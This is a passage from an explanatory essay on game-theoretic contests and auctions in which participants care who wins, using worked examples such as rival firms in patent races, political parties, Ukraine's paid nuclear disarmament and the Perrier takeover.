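As long as neighbours harm each other by less than the value of the prize, this is the only equilibrium. But if they benefit each other by at least half of the prize, there are two more, in which every second contestant spends 22.2 and the others spend nothing. Each idle contestant then has two active neighbours, one of whom wins two thirds of the time. With a benefit of 50, an idle contestant expects 33.3, while an active one expects only 11.1 from the prize after subtracting its spending. Every contestant would prefer the equilibrium in which it is idle, but the model doesn't determine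 which one occurs.

A contestant's spending also depends on how many others it is linked to and whether they are enemies or friends. In a star network, one central contestant is linked to five others, who have no links to each other. If linked contestants each lose 50 when the other wins, the central contestant has five enemies and spends 32.5, while the others have one enemy each and spend 13.9. If linked contestants instead each gain 20 or more when the other wins, the central contestant spends nothing and the others spend 16 each.

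Many real contestants have both friends and enemies among their rivals. In another of Boosey and Brown's examples, each of six contestants has one bitter enemy and four mild friends. Suppose that the enemy's victory lowers a contestant's payoff by 90, a victory by either of two friends raises it by 30, and a victory by either of the other two raises it by 15. These effects add up to zero, and in one equilibrium everyone spends 13.9, the same as if nobody cared who else won.

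But there are also equilibria in which one pair of enemies fights, spending 47.5 each, and the other four watch. Any of the three pairs could be the one that fights. Each onlooker has some liking for both fighters and expects to gain 22.5 whatever happens, so it has little reason to join such an expensive fight. Knowing exactly how all six feel about each other is therefore not enough to predict whether there will be a mild contest among everyone or a fierce one between two.

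Boosey and Brown prove that every network of this kind has at least one equilibrium if no effect is as large as the prize. They also prove that there is only one equilibrium if the effects are weak enough, and how weak they must be depends on the shape of the network. Multiple equilibria make it hard to predict a contest from the contestants' interests alone.

### Extremes and the centre

In politics, people often care how far the winner's position is from their own. Linster's other three-player example, as Klose and Kovenock describe it, fits a contest between a left, a centre and a right party. Suppose each party values its own victory at 100. The left and right parties each value a centre victory at 50 and a victory by the party at the other end at 25, and the centre values a victory by either of them at 50.

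The left and right parties each spend 16, while the centre spends 8 and wins only 20 percent of the time. A centre victory would be worth 200 to the three parties combined, compared with 175 for a victory by either extreme. The centre spends less because its reach is only 50 against either rival, while the left and right have a reach of 75 against each other.

As in a two-party contest, the parties' spending depends only on the differences in value between outcomes. They would spend the same if every value were 100 lower, so that a rival's victory actually harmed them.

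Esteban and Ray (1999), in *Conflict and Distribution*, extend this kind of model to groups of different sizes, such as religious communities or income classes. All members of a group want the same things, and each additional unit of effort costs a person more than the last. The condition for each group is that

s·(s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …) = r·c′(r)

Here s is the group's chance of winning, and s₁, s₂ and so on are its rivals' chances. The distances d₁, d₂ and so on are how much better the group's members like their own outcome than each rival's. On the right, r is the effort of each member and c′(r) is the cost of one more unit. If every group has one member and effort always costs one per unit, this is Linster's condition multiplied by the contestant's chance of winning.

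Esteban and Ray measure conflict by total effort. Under suitable assumptions about costs, they prove that increasing the distance between any two groups raises conflict. They also prove that when hostility is mutual, two opposed groups of equal size produce the most conflict.

A society doesn't always become more peaceful as it moves away from an even split. Suppose that effort lowers each member's utility by half the square of that effort, and that a win by any rival group lowers it by 1. Three equal groups then produce a conflict of 0.471 per person. If one group shrinks to 16 percent of the population and the others grow equally, conflict falls slightly, to 0.467, but if that group disappears, conflict rises to 0.5. Splitting one of the two remaining groups in half reduces conflict to 0.459 and raises the intact group's chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent, which gives the intact group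 a modest reason to divide its rival.

When hostility isn't mutual, three groups can produce more conflict than two. In one of Esteban and Ray's examples, each of three groups strongly dislikes the outcome that one rival wants, but that rival only mildly dislikes the outcome the group wants. Any two of the groups on their own produce a conflict of at most 1, because one of them only mildly dislikes what the other wants. Three equal groups produce 1.37, because each faces a rival whose preferred outcome it strongly dislikes.

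On the political line, Esteban and Ray find that extremists spend more per person than centrists when the groups are of equal size, but less when the extremist groups are small enough. Suppose that costs are the same as before and that the two extremes are twice as far from each other as from the centre. An extremist then spends 37 percent more than a centrist if each group is a third of the population, the same amount if each extreme is a quarter, and 23 percent less if each extreme is a tenth.

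Public conflict can therefore make a divided society look more extreme than it is, and a fairly united one look more moderate. Esteban and Ray suggest India and the Scandinavian countries as possible examples but don't test this with data.

This result depends on their assumption that each group acts as one. If every member of a large group agrees to do a little more, the group's total effort rises a lot, which gives large groups an advantage. Klose and Kovenock point out that this advantage can be big enough to make centrists spend more than extremists. But members who decide for themselves may leave the work to others, as most of the residents did in Baik and Lee's airport model.

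Boosey and Brown apply their network model to this case, with two alliances whose members each choose their own effort. Suppose one alliance has four members and the other has two, the prize is 100, and each person gains 50 when an ally wins and loses 50 when an enemy does. Each member of the larger alliance spends 11.9, and each member of the smaller one spends 21.5. The larger alliance wins only 53 percent of the time. If each alliance acted as a single unit, as Esteban and Ray assume, and the distances between them were equal, all six people would spend the same amount and the larger alliance would win 67 percent of the time.

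## When the highest effort always wins

In the lottery contest between three firms, the harmless firm spent half as much as either rival and still won the patent 20 percent of the time, through luck. In an all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins, the harmless firm never wins.

### Radicals and centrists

Klose and Kovenock replace the lottery rule in Linster's model with an all-pay auction. They assume that any two contestants have the same reach against each other, where reach is the most effort a contestant would exert to win rather than let a particular rival win.

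They call a contestant a radical if it belongs to every pair with the highest reach, and a centrist otherwise. In the patent example with a harm of 50, firms 1 and 3 are radicals, with a reach of 150 against each other, and firm 2 is a centrist, because every pair that includes it has a reach of only 100. The label depends only on how much two rivals would pay to stop each other, so a radical need not hold extreme opinions. If every pair has the same reach, there are no radicals.

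### Why the centrist stays out

Klose and Kovenock prove that a contest between two radicals and one centrist has exactly one equilibrium. The centrist bids nothing, and each radical picks a bid at random between zero and their common reach, with every amount equally likely.

To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose firm 2 stays out. Firms 1 and 3 are then in an ordinary all-pay auction between two contestants with an effective prize of 150, so both bid evenly between 0 and 150. If firm 2 now enters with a bid of b, it has to beat both of them at once, and it gains

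100·(b/150)² − b

on average. This is negative for every bid up to 150. A bid of 75 wins a quarter of the time, so it brings in 25 and costs 75. A bid of 150 wins for certain but costs 50 more than the patent is worth.

Firm 2 stays out because any harm between firms 1 and 3, however small, pushes their highest bids above 100, which is what the patent is worth to firm 2. If they were harmless to each other, firm 2 would still have to beat both, but they would bid only up to 100, and firm 2 could break even by bidding exactly 100. This is why three equal contestants have the many equilibria that Baye and colleagues found.

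The harder part of the proof is ruling out other equilibria. A key step shows that the radicals' highest bids must be above the centrist's. Suppose instead that all three firms had the same highest bid. That bid couldn't be more than 100, because firm 2 would never pay more. Either radical could win for certain by bidding just over 100, and would end up at about zero. But all three firms must sometimes bid at or near zero, and at least one radical loses for certain when it does. Some of those losses are to the other radical and cost it 50, so its low bids leave it below zero on average. A contestant who bids at random must do equally well with every bid it uses, so this radical would do better by bidding just over 100, and this can't be an equilibrium. The rest of the proof shows that the two radicals must bid in the same way, and that the centrist then can't recover the cost of any positive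 bid.

Adding more centrists doesn't disturb this equilibrium, because each newcomer would have to outbid both radicals and couldn't do so profitably. If there were ten harmless firms instead of one, together they would win 71 percent of the time under the lottery rule. But the all-pay auction has an equilibrium in which all ten stay out and one of the two enemies always wins.

The same thing happens to the centre party in the earlier example of three political parties. The left and right have a reach of 75 against each other, so they spend 75 between them on average and the centre spends nothing. Under the lottery rule, the three parties spent 40 in total.

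### The three firms under different rules

In the all-pay auction, firms 1 and 3 spend 75 each on average. Each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, which averages to a gain of 25, so its expected payoff after spending is 25 − 75 = −50. Each would get the same payoff by giving up and letting the other win.

Firm 2, the centrist, can win a winner-pay auction. Klose and Kovenock cite an equilibrium from Funk's *Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (1996) in which the centrist wins by bidding its reach, here 100. Firms 1 and 3 have no reason to outbid it, because they lose nothing when firm 2 wins and the patent isn't worth more than 100 to them. Firm 2 can bid its full 100 because it pays only if it wins. In the all-pay auction, a bid of 100 would win only 44 percent of the time against the two radicals, and firm 2 would pay it regardless.

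But firm 2 isn't sure to win a winner-pay auction. Funk and the economists Jehiel and Moldovanu both found that such auctions can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In this example, firms 1 and 3 may also bid each other up to 150 out of fear, and firm 2 then has no reason to join in.

| Rule | Total expected spending | Firm 2's chance | Expected payoff of firms 1 and 3 (each) | Expected payoff of firm 2 |
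|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 80 | 20% | −12 | 4 |
| All-pay auction | 150 | 0% | −50 | 0 |
| Winner-pay auction, firm 2 wins | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Winner-pay auction, firm 1 or 3 wins | 150 | 0% | −50 | 0 |

Contestants do better in an all-pay auction than in a winner-pay auction in some cases, and worse in others. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2015) gives examples of both.

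### When only two contestants compete

The 2015 paper also derives the exact condition under which an all-pay auction has an equilibrium with only two active contestants. Everyone else must be unwilling to enter, given how those two bid. In an ordinary all-pay auction, this condition usually holds by some margin, so small harms don't change the result.

Suppose three contestants value a prize at 100, 80 and 50, and none of them cares who else wins. Contestant 1 bids a random amount between 0 and 80, with every amount equally likely. Contestant 2 bids nothing 20 percent of the time and otherwise does the same as contestant 1. Contestant 3 stays out because it would have to bid 80 to be sure of winning a prize it values at only 50.

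Now suppose that contestant 3 would also lose h if contestant 1 won. Contestant 1 wins 60 percent of the time, so a sure victory is now worth 50 + 0.6h to contestant 3. If h is below 50, that is still less than 80, so contestant 3 does nothing to prevent the harm and the other two bid as before. With three equal contestants there is no such gap, which is why even a tiny harm between two of them matters.

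Sometimes there is no equilibrium with only two active contestants. Konrad (2005), in *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, gives an example where one firm owns a minority stake in a rival but has no control over it. Because of the stake, the firm loses less if that rival wins, which is a small identity-dependent benefit.

Let three firms value a contract at 100, 95 and 80, and let firm 1 own 30 percent of firm 2. Firm 1 would then pay only 71.5 to win rather than let firm 2 win, but it would still pay 100 to stop firm 3. No pair can keep the remaining firm out:

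- If firms 1 and 2 compete, neither bids above 71.5, so firm 3 can enter and win at a profit.
- If firms 2 and 3 compete, firm 1 enters, because it gets nothing when firm 3 wins.
- If firms 1 and 3 compete, neither bids above 80, so firm 2 enters.

With these values, Konrad's formulas rule out an equilibrium with two active firms for any stake between about 21 and 36 percent. With a larger stake, firm 1 can stay out of the contest and let firm 2 compete.

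Without a stake in firm 2, firm 1 would expect a profit of 100 − 95 = 5 and firm 2 would expect nothing. If firm 1 has a 40 percent stake, there is an equilibrium in which it doesn't bid, firm 2 competes only with the weaker firm 3, and firm 2's expected profit is 95 − 80 = 15. Firm 1's share of that is 6, more than the 5 it expected from competing without the stake. The customer may do worse, because the firm that values the contract most never gets it and the firm that values it least gets it 42 percent of the time.

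A stake in the other direction avoids this drawback. If firm 2 owns 10 percent of firm 1, it has less reason to beat firm 1 and bids less. Firm 1's expected profit rises from 5 to 15, and its chance of winning rises from 52.5 to 57.5 percent.

### Identical contestants with different payoffs

For all-pay contests without such externalities, *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) gives a simple way to calculate each contestant's expected payoff without working out how they bid. A contestant's reach, in this model, is the highest bid at which winning is still worthwhile. With a single prize, the threshold is the second-highest reach. Each contestant's expected payoff is what it would get by winning with a bid equal to the threshold, or zero if that is negative. With values of 100, 80 and 50, the threshold is 80 and the payoffs are 20, 0 and 0.

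The formula gives the payoffs in every equilibrium, apart from some special cases such as ties for second place. It covers contestants with very different costs, and Siegel extends it to several prizes. He also shows that identical contestants always get identical payoffs. If one did better than the other, the one doing worse could bid slightly more than the other's highest bid and do at least as well.

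Klose and Kovenock show that these results fail when contestants care who beats them. A contestant may have a different reach against each rival, so there may be no single ranking to start from. The value of losing also depends on who wins.

Twins can end up with different payoffs. Suppose that firms 1 and 3 are friends instead of enemies, and each gains 50 if the other gets the patent. They now have a reach of 50 against each other and 100 against firm 2, so firm 2 becomes the only radical. In one equilibrium, firm 1 stays out while firms 2 and 3 each bid uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Firm 3's expected payoff is 0, because its bids cost as much as they bring in on average. Firm 1's expected payoff is 25, because it spends nothing and gains 50 when firm 3 wins, which happens half the time.

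Firm 3 can't get the same payoff by copying firm 1, because if it also bid nothing, firm 2 would win and neither friend would gain. In a second equilibrium the two friends swap roles, and in a third both take part and each of the three firms expects 15.7. The firms' expected payoffs total 47.2 in the third equilibrium, compared with 25 when one friend stays out, but the friend who stays out would rather have its 25 than 15.7.

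### Which rule fits a technology race?

A firm that loses a technology race doesn't get its research money back, so the race isn't a winner-pay auction. Economists have modelled such races with each of the other two rules.

The choice between the lottery rule and the all-pay auction depends on how much luck is involved. The lottery rule fits better when nobody knows which approach will work, as in much drug research, because a small laboratory may beat a large one. If everyone knows what to build and the firm that spends most will almost certainly finish first, the all-pay auction fits better. The race for EPO involved a good deal of luck, since the outcome depended on what a court thought of the two firms' patents.

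But the harmless firm can drop out even when luck still plays a large part in who wins. Suppose each firm's effort is raised to the power of 1.2 before its share of the total is calculated, so that effort counts only slightly more than in the lottery contest. If firms 1 and 3 did not harm each other, all three firms would compete. With a harm of 50, there is an equilibrium in which firms 1 and 3 spend 45 each and firm 2 stays out. A small change in how much effort counts can therefore eliminate the 20 percent chance firm 2 has in the lottery contest, so harmless firms can't be relied on to keep competing when their rivals harm each other.

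The rule also affects whether helping the harmless firm is worthwhile. If a government pays a third of firm 2's research costs, firm 2's chance of winning the lottery contest rises from 20 to 43 percent. In the all-pay auction, the same subsidy may achieve nothing, because firm 2 would still have to pay 100, the full value of the patent to it, to bid 150. With a larger subsidy, firm 2 would compete. Klose and Kovenock suggest that a tight enough limit on a radical's budget might also give the centrist a chance.

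Reducing the harm itself lowers total spending under both rules, but by much more when luck plays no part. If firms 1 and 3 stopped harming each other, total spending would fall from 80 to 66.7 in the lottery contest and from 150 to 100 in the all-pay auction.

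## Auctions in which the losers fear the winner

Unlike most contests, an auction has a seller, who can profit from the buyers' fear of each other. Sometimes the seller earns more by keeping the object than by selling it.

### Paying Ukraine not to sell

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine ended up with the world's third largest nuclear arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles that by one estimate would have cost over $5 billion a year to maintain. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, treat Ukraine as a seller. Several countries, particularly in the Middle East, were interested in buying nuclear material or whole weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles but were very worried about who else might get them.

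Ukraine gave up the weapons, and the two countries that feared a sale paid for it. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and another $200 million. Russia apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process*, Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to send the warheads to Russia for elimination in return for security assurances, help with dismantling, and compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The compensation was fuel rods for Ukraine's reactors, according to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*.

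Similarly, but on a smaller scale, China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

### Why refusing to take part is no escape

In the model, a seller owns one object that several buyers want. For each pair of buyers, a table lists how much each would lose if the other got the object. Nobody gains or loses if the seller keeps it. The seller announces a procedure and sticks to it, and each buyer decides whether to take part. The seller can't charge a buyer who refuses or force that buyer to take the object.

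As in the earlier contests, a buyer who stays out can still be harmed when a rival wins. Jehiel and colleagues write that buyers can't "escape to the moon". How much a buyer who refuses to take part will suffer depends on what the seller does next. Economists usually treat people's outside option, meaning what they get if they refuse a deal, as fixed in advance. In this model it is endogenous, which means it depends on the sale procedure that the seller designs.

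The seller does best by making each buyer's outside option as bad as possible. If a buyer refuses, the object goes to the rival that buyer fears most.

Suppose three buyers each value the object at 10, and each would lose 8 if another buyer got it. If all three take part, each pays the seller just under 8 and the seller keeps the object. If one refuses, one of the others gets the object and the refuser loses 8. So each buyer slightly prefers to pay, and the seller collects just under 24 without selling anything.

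In an ordinary winner-pay auction, the same buyers would bid up to 18, since winning is worth 10 and avoids a loss of 8. The winner would end up at 10 − 18 = −8, the same as each loser. Buyers do equally badly under the other procedure, but the seller gets 24 instead of 18. The seller's extra 6 comes from avoiding a sale that would benefit the winner by 10 and harm the losers by a total of 16.

In general, call a buyer's greatest possible loss its worst fear, and write f₁, f₂ and so on for the worst fears of the buyers. The net value of a sale is what the object is worth to the buyer who gets it, minus the total harm to the other buyers. Write S for the highest net value that any sale would have. The seller's greatest possible revenue is then

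(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) + max(0, S)

In the example, S is 10 − 16 = −6, so the second term is zero and the revenue is 8 + 8 + 8 = 24. If each buyer valued the object at 30 instead, S would be 14, and the seller would sell it and collect 38.

No procedure can bring in more than this. A buyer can always refuse, and then loses at most its worst fear, so the buyers' payoffs must add up to at least minus the sum of their worst fears. The payoffs of the seller and the buyers together equal the net value of the sale, or zero if there is no sale, so they add up to at most max(0, S). Subtracting the buyers' lowest possible total from max(0, S) gives the formula.

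### Charging the losers as well

When the harms differ, the seller may sell to one buyer and charge the others for choosing a winner they can live with. Suppose three firms again value the object at 10, but with these harms:

| Winner | Firm 1 loses | Firm 2 loses | Firm 3 loses | Net value of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | – | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Firm 2 | 5 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 4 | – | −3 |

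The worst fears are 9, 4 and 8, which total 21. The best sale is to firm 2 and has a net value of 3, so the seller can collect 24. Firm 2 pays 14 for the object. Firm 1 pays 4 because the seller could have sold to firm 3, which would have harmed firm 1 by another 4. Firm 3 pays 6 for a similar reason. Each firm ends up as badly off as if its worst fear had come true (ignoring the tiny discount that makes it willing to take part).

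The seller never has to carry out a threat, because every buyer takes part. Jehiel and colleagues add rules for cases where several buyers refuse, so that a buyer does slightly better by taking part, whatever the others do. Some of these rules require the seller to pay a buyer, but in equilibrium the seller never has to.

### When the seller doesn't know the harms

So far, the seller has known how much each buyer values the object and how much harm each sale would do. Jehiel and colleagues also study the case where only the buyer knows its own value and the harm its victory would do to others. In their example with two buyers, each buyer's value and the harm it would do to the other are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

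If one buyer refuses to take part, the seller gives the object to the other buyer, which harms the refuser by 1/2 on average. If both take part, the seller sells to the one with the higher value, but only if that value is at least 3/4. Without the harm, the best minimum price would be 1/2, and the chance of a sale would be 75 percent instead of 44 percent.

Every buyer pays at least 3/8, even one with a value below 3/4, who has no chance of getting the object. That buyer still faces a one in four chance that the other buyer gets the object, with an average harm of 1/2, so the expected harm is 1/8. Adding the payment of 3/8 brings the buyer's expected loss to 1/2, the same as the loss from refusing.

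The seller expects to collect 107/96, or about 1.11. That is more than the object could be worth to either buyer, and well above the 0.42 that the best auction would bring in without the harm. Charging each buyer 1/2 and never selling would bring in 1, so nearly all of the revenue comes from each buyer's fear that the other will win.

The outcome is no longer always the best one for the people involved. The harm a buyer would do to others doesn't affect what that buyer is willing to pay, so the seller can't base its decision on that harm and has to use the average harm instead. The seller may therefore sell the object to a buyer who values it at 0.8 even if this harms the other buyer by 0.95, but won't sell it to one who values it at 0.7 even if this would harm nobody.

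A seller who can charge only the winner may instead sell more often. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000), in *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers*, study a simpler auction because they consider the commitment needed for the 1996 procedure unrealistic. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In one of their examples, two buyers again have values between 0 and 1, and losing to the other costs a buyer 0.5. Each bids its value plus 0.5, so a buyer who values the object at 0.3 bids 0.8.

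Suppose the object is worth 0.25 to the seller. Without the harm, the seller would set a minimum price of 0.625. With the harm, the seller's best minimum price is zero, even though the seller may then sell to a buyer who values the object less than the seller does. With a high minimum price, the object might remain unsold, so the buyers would be less afraid of losing and would bid less. Yet a sale benefits the seller and the two buyers as a group only if the winner values the object at more than 0.75, because the seller gives up an object worth 0.25 and the loser suffers a harm of 0.5.

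Fear of the winner can lead to too few sales or too many, depending on whether the seller can collect money from people who don't get the object.

### Prices that depend on beliefs

*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. As in the patent example, such an auction can have several equilibria, because what a buyer will pay depends on who it thinks would win if it didn't.

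Say that three firms value an object at 10. Firms 1 and 2 each lose 8 if the other wins but only 2 if firm 3 wins. Firm 3 loses 5 if either of them wins. There are two possible outcomes:

- If firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, both bid about 18, and one of them wins at that price. The winner and the other enemy both end up at −8, and firm 3 ends up at −5.
- If firms 1 and 2 both expect firm 3 to win, they bid only 12, which is what it is worth to them to stop firm 3. Firm 3 would pay up to 15 to stop either of them, so it wins with a bid just above 12. All three firms end up at about −2.

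The firms' expectations turn out to be right in both cases, so the harms alone don't determine the price. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that this can't happen without such harms, because then the buyer who values the object most wins in every equilibrium (leaving aside ties).

All three firms prefer the lower price, and firm 1 can bring it about by leaving before the auction starts. Firm 2 then fears only firm 3 and bids no more than 12. Firm 3 wins, and firm 1's payoff is −2 instead of −8. So if firms can decide publicly whether to take part, there is no equilibrium in which all three enter and bid the price up to 18.

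### When the winner should have stayed away

With the harms in the earlier table, the winner is clear if all three firms take part. Firm 3 will pay up to 18 to stop firm 1, whose win would do it 8 in harm. Firm 1 will pay up to 19 to stop firm 3, so it wins at a price of about 18, for a net payoff of −8.

If firm 1 stays away, firm 3 will pay up to 12 to stop firm 2, and firm 2 will pay up to 14 to stop firm 3. Firm 2 wins at about 12, and firm 1 ends up at −5, which is better for it than winning. The other two firms also do better than before, and only the seller does worse, getting 12 instead of 18.

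Firm 1 has to make sure that it can't bid, because turning up and planning to bid nothing wouldn't work. If its rivals expected it to bid nothing, firm 2 would again win at about 12. But firm 1 would then want to outbid firm 2, because getting the object for a little over 12 is better than losing 5. Firm 3 would foresee this and raise its bid to stop firm 1, and firm 1 would have to pay about 18 after all.

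Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest some ways to do that. Many tenders require a deposit by a fixed deadline, so a firm can let the deadline pass. A sports team could sign another quarterback before the bidding starts. Jehiel and Moldovanu admit that none of these methods is perfect. The methods also work only if rivals know who is taking part, so a seller could prevent them by keeping the list of bidders secret.

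### The fight over Perrier

A firm that expects to lose may also do better by leaving the auction, because its presence may be driving the winner to bid so much. Jehiel and Moldovanu use this to explain a 1992 takeover battle in which the French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli family, the owners of Fiat, fought over the mineral water company Perrier. BSN then proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, should have Perrier. The Economist explained that BSN's boss was more afraid of the Agnellis than of Nestlé.

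Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all three bidders value Perrier at 10. The Agnellis would lose 9 if BSN won and 2 if Nestlé won. Nestlé would lose 4 if BSN won and 3 if the Agnellis won. BSN would lose 8 if the Agnellis won and 5 if Nestlé won. If all three bid, the Agnellis win at about 18, mainly to stop BSN. If BSN withdraws, the Agnellis will pay only up to 12 to stop Nestlé, while Nestlé will pay up to 13 to stop the Agnellis. Nestlé then wins, and BSN loses 5 instead of 8.

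BSN made its withdrawal credible by selling its Perrier shares to Nestlé. Jehiel and Moldovanu don't mention that BSN also got something in return. According to a European Commission decision, Nestlé had agreed in January 1992 to sell BSN one of Perrier's springs, Volvic. The Independent called Volvic a consolation prize and reported that the Agnellis were to get a handsome price for their own shares. The Commission later made Nestlé sell other brands with about 20 percent of the French market, but the Volvic sale went ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1992).

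So BSN may have withdrawn because it feared the Agnellis, because it wanted Volvic, or for both reasons. The case shows that a firm can help one rival to stop another, but it isn't clear evidence that firms give up a contest without being paid.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

If several buyers fear the same rival, each would prefer that another buyer pay to keep the object from that rival. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005), a survey of this research, gives an example with two established firms and a newcomer that wants a licence to enter their market. Suppose the licence is worth 10 to the newcomer and nothing to the established firms, each of which would lose 15 if the newcomer entered.

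Either established firm would pay 10 to keep the newcomer out, but if one pays, the other is protected for free. There is no equilibrium in which both are certain to take part, because a firm that expected to pay would do better to skip the auction and let the other pay. If each relies on the other to bid, the newcomer may get in.

A seller who could threaten each firm separately would collect 15 from each, or 30 in total, compared with 10 in an ordinary auction. Selling two licences instead of one could also help the established firms, since each could buy one for 10. But each would have a reason to pay only if it expected the other to pay too.

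This may explain some "sleeping" patents, which nobody uses. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model of three competing manufacturers, an invention cuts costs only for the least efficient one. If the invention is a moderate improvement, each of the other two would pay more to block it than the third would pay to use it. One of them buys the patent and shelves it, and consumers never get the lower prices. If the improvement is large enough, the inefficient firm outbids the others and uses it.

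Bargaining can stall for a similar reason. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) models a seller who meets one of several buyers at random in each round and either makes an offer or waits. If nobody has bought the object by the last round, the seller keeps it but gets no value from it.

Suppose there are three buyers who value the object at about 10, the first two very slightly more than the third. Buyers 1 and 2 would each lose 9 if buyer 3 got it, and no other sale harms anyone. Working backwards from the deadline:

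- In the last round, the seller takes about 10 from anyone.
- One round earlier, buyers 1 and 2 will each pay 13, because there is a one in three chance that the seller will meet buyer 3 next and sell to it, which would cost them 9.
- Two rounds before the end, they will pay only 12, because the other one might buy in the next round and remove the danger.
- Three rounds before the end, they will pay only 11.3. The seller expects to get about 12 by waiting, and so waits.

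However many rounds there are, a sale can happen only in the last three. Each of the frightened buyers hopes that the other will step in. Neither does if the seller meets buyer 3 in all three rounds, which has a 1 in 27 chance of happening. In this model, waiting does not itself reduce anyone's payoff. *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) finds that delay can occur even without a deadline, with long periods of waiting between short periods in which a sale is possible.

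### Why agreements among buyers are unstable

In the example where the seller collects 24 for keeping the object, the three buyers could agree not to take part. The seller would then keep the object and collect nothing, and each buyer would end up at zero instead of −8. But under the rules of the 1996 procedure, any buyer who broke the agreement and took part alone would get the object for slightly less than 10. The agreement would collapse unless the buyers could pay or punish each other.

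One might expect such payments to solve the problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that they usually don't, at least if any group is free to abandon an agreement and make its own. With the same three buyers:

- Suppose they all agree not to buy. The seller and buyer 1 can break away and trade at a price of 5, which makes each of them better off by 5.
- Suppose buyer 1 does buy at 5. Buyers 2 and 3 would lose 16 between them, so they can offer the seller 6 to keep the object. The seller prefers 6 to 5, and they prefer paying 3 each to losing 8 each.
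- Suppose buyers 2 and 3 do pay the seller 6. They could pay buyer 1 a total of 2 to join them in refusing to buy, and stop paying the seller. All three buyers would be better off, but then the seller would again want to trade with one of them.

This instability ends only if a buyer values the object at no less than twice the total harm that its victory does to the others, or 32 in this case. The others then can't afford to bribe both the seller and the buyer out of the deal. This result assumes that a group breaks away only if it would gain even if everyone else responded in the way that was worst for it. That is the most cautious assumption about such groups, and agreements would be even less stable if groups were bolder.

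Jehiel and Moldovanu's example is a contract to build a high-speed railway in South Korea. The winner would have to pass on its technology to local firms, helping to create a new competitor. The French and German governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom, the two European bidders, to form a joint venture, which could have lowered the cost of competing and let them share the profits. Both companies refused. The deal between Nestlé and BSN, however, survived. Signed contracts are hard to break, and the theory leaves out the cost of breaking them.

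### Can the seller keep its promises?

A seller can earn revenue from not selling only by committing to keep the object off the market. A seller who has collected 24 for keeping the object still has it, and could auction it for 18. Buyers who expected this wouldn't pay the 24. The seller can commit by destroying the object, and Jehiel and colleagues cite Ukraine's dismantling of its weapons as an example.

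The threats are also hard to carry out. If buyer 1 refuses to pay, the seller is supposed to sell to one of the others. But buyer 1 would still pay up to 8 to prevent the sale, so the seller would be tempted to ask again. If buyer 1 expects that, it has good reason to refuse the first time. Jehiel and colleagues expect that sellers who can't commit will produce even worse outcomes for the people involved.

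The seller depends on promises too. In return for its warheads, Ukraine received, among other things, security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, which it had to rely on after the warheads were gone. Russia broke its promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, as Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) recounts. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where buyers pay in cash.

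Even a sensible first sale may not last if the buyer can resell. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe a case with four firms in which nobody can commit to future actions and the current owner makes the offers. The firms' combined value, after subtracting all the harms, would be highest if firm 1 used the object, at 6.5. But firm 2 ends up with it no matter who owns it first, and the total is 6.1.

If firm 1 owns the object near the deadline, selling it to firm 2 earns the two of them a joint gain of 2.6 and costs the other two firms 3. The other two would pay to stop the sale, but they have no say in it. If every firm could veto every sale, the object would end up where it most benefited the four firms as a group.

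### People who can't pay

The 1996 procedure is efficient only for the seller and the buyers. Suppose the three buyers value the object at 30 each and would lose 8 each if another got it. The best sale then has a net value of 14 (30 minus 8 for each of the two losers), so the seller goes ahead, even if the sale would cost people outside the auction 500. This is the familiar problem of bystander harm, except that the seller, as well as the rivals, ignores the harm.

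In Ukraine's case, the governments that paid had their own reasons to fear a sale, and many other people benefited as a result. But a seller who wants money has little reason to consider the fears of a poor country that can't pay much, even if that country borders the most likely buyer of a bomb.

Governments can make the same mistake when they sell public property. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider an auction of four blocks of radio spectrum in which each phone company may buy up to two. Suppose a company earns 10 with one block in a market with three companies, and 25 with two blocks in a market with only two. The second block is worth 15 to a company that already has one, while a third company would pay only 10 to enter. Two companies therefore buy all four blocks, and customers get less competition. A government could avoid this by reserving a block for a third company, or by including the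 effect on customers when it values each possible sale.

### Is it extortion?

The payments look like protection money. In the first example, each of the three buyers would like to use the object, yet each ends up with a payoff of −8 and would be better off if the object had never existed. The seller makes more when the object is more dangerous. If each buyer stood to lose 20 instead of 8, the seller would collect 60 for keeping it.

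Some of these arrangements are legitimate. An inventor is free to license a patent to a firm's competitor, and the firm may pay to prevent it. Jehiel and Moldovanu use the word "chutzpah" for a licensing scheme in which the inventor can collect payments even without granting a licence. In Ukraine's case, the buyers also got something for their money, because Ukraine gave up the weapons.

But in the model, the seller already has the object. If sellers can acquire or build dangerous things, paying them to hold back gives others a reason to acquire or build them too. This applies to AI developers as much as to nuclear powers. Ukraine inherited its missiles, so paying it probably encouraged imitators less than paying a country that had built a bomb hoping to be bought off would have.

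## Why contestants take too little care

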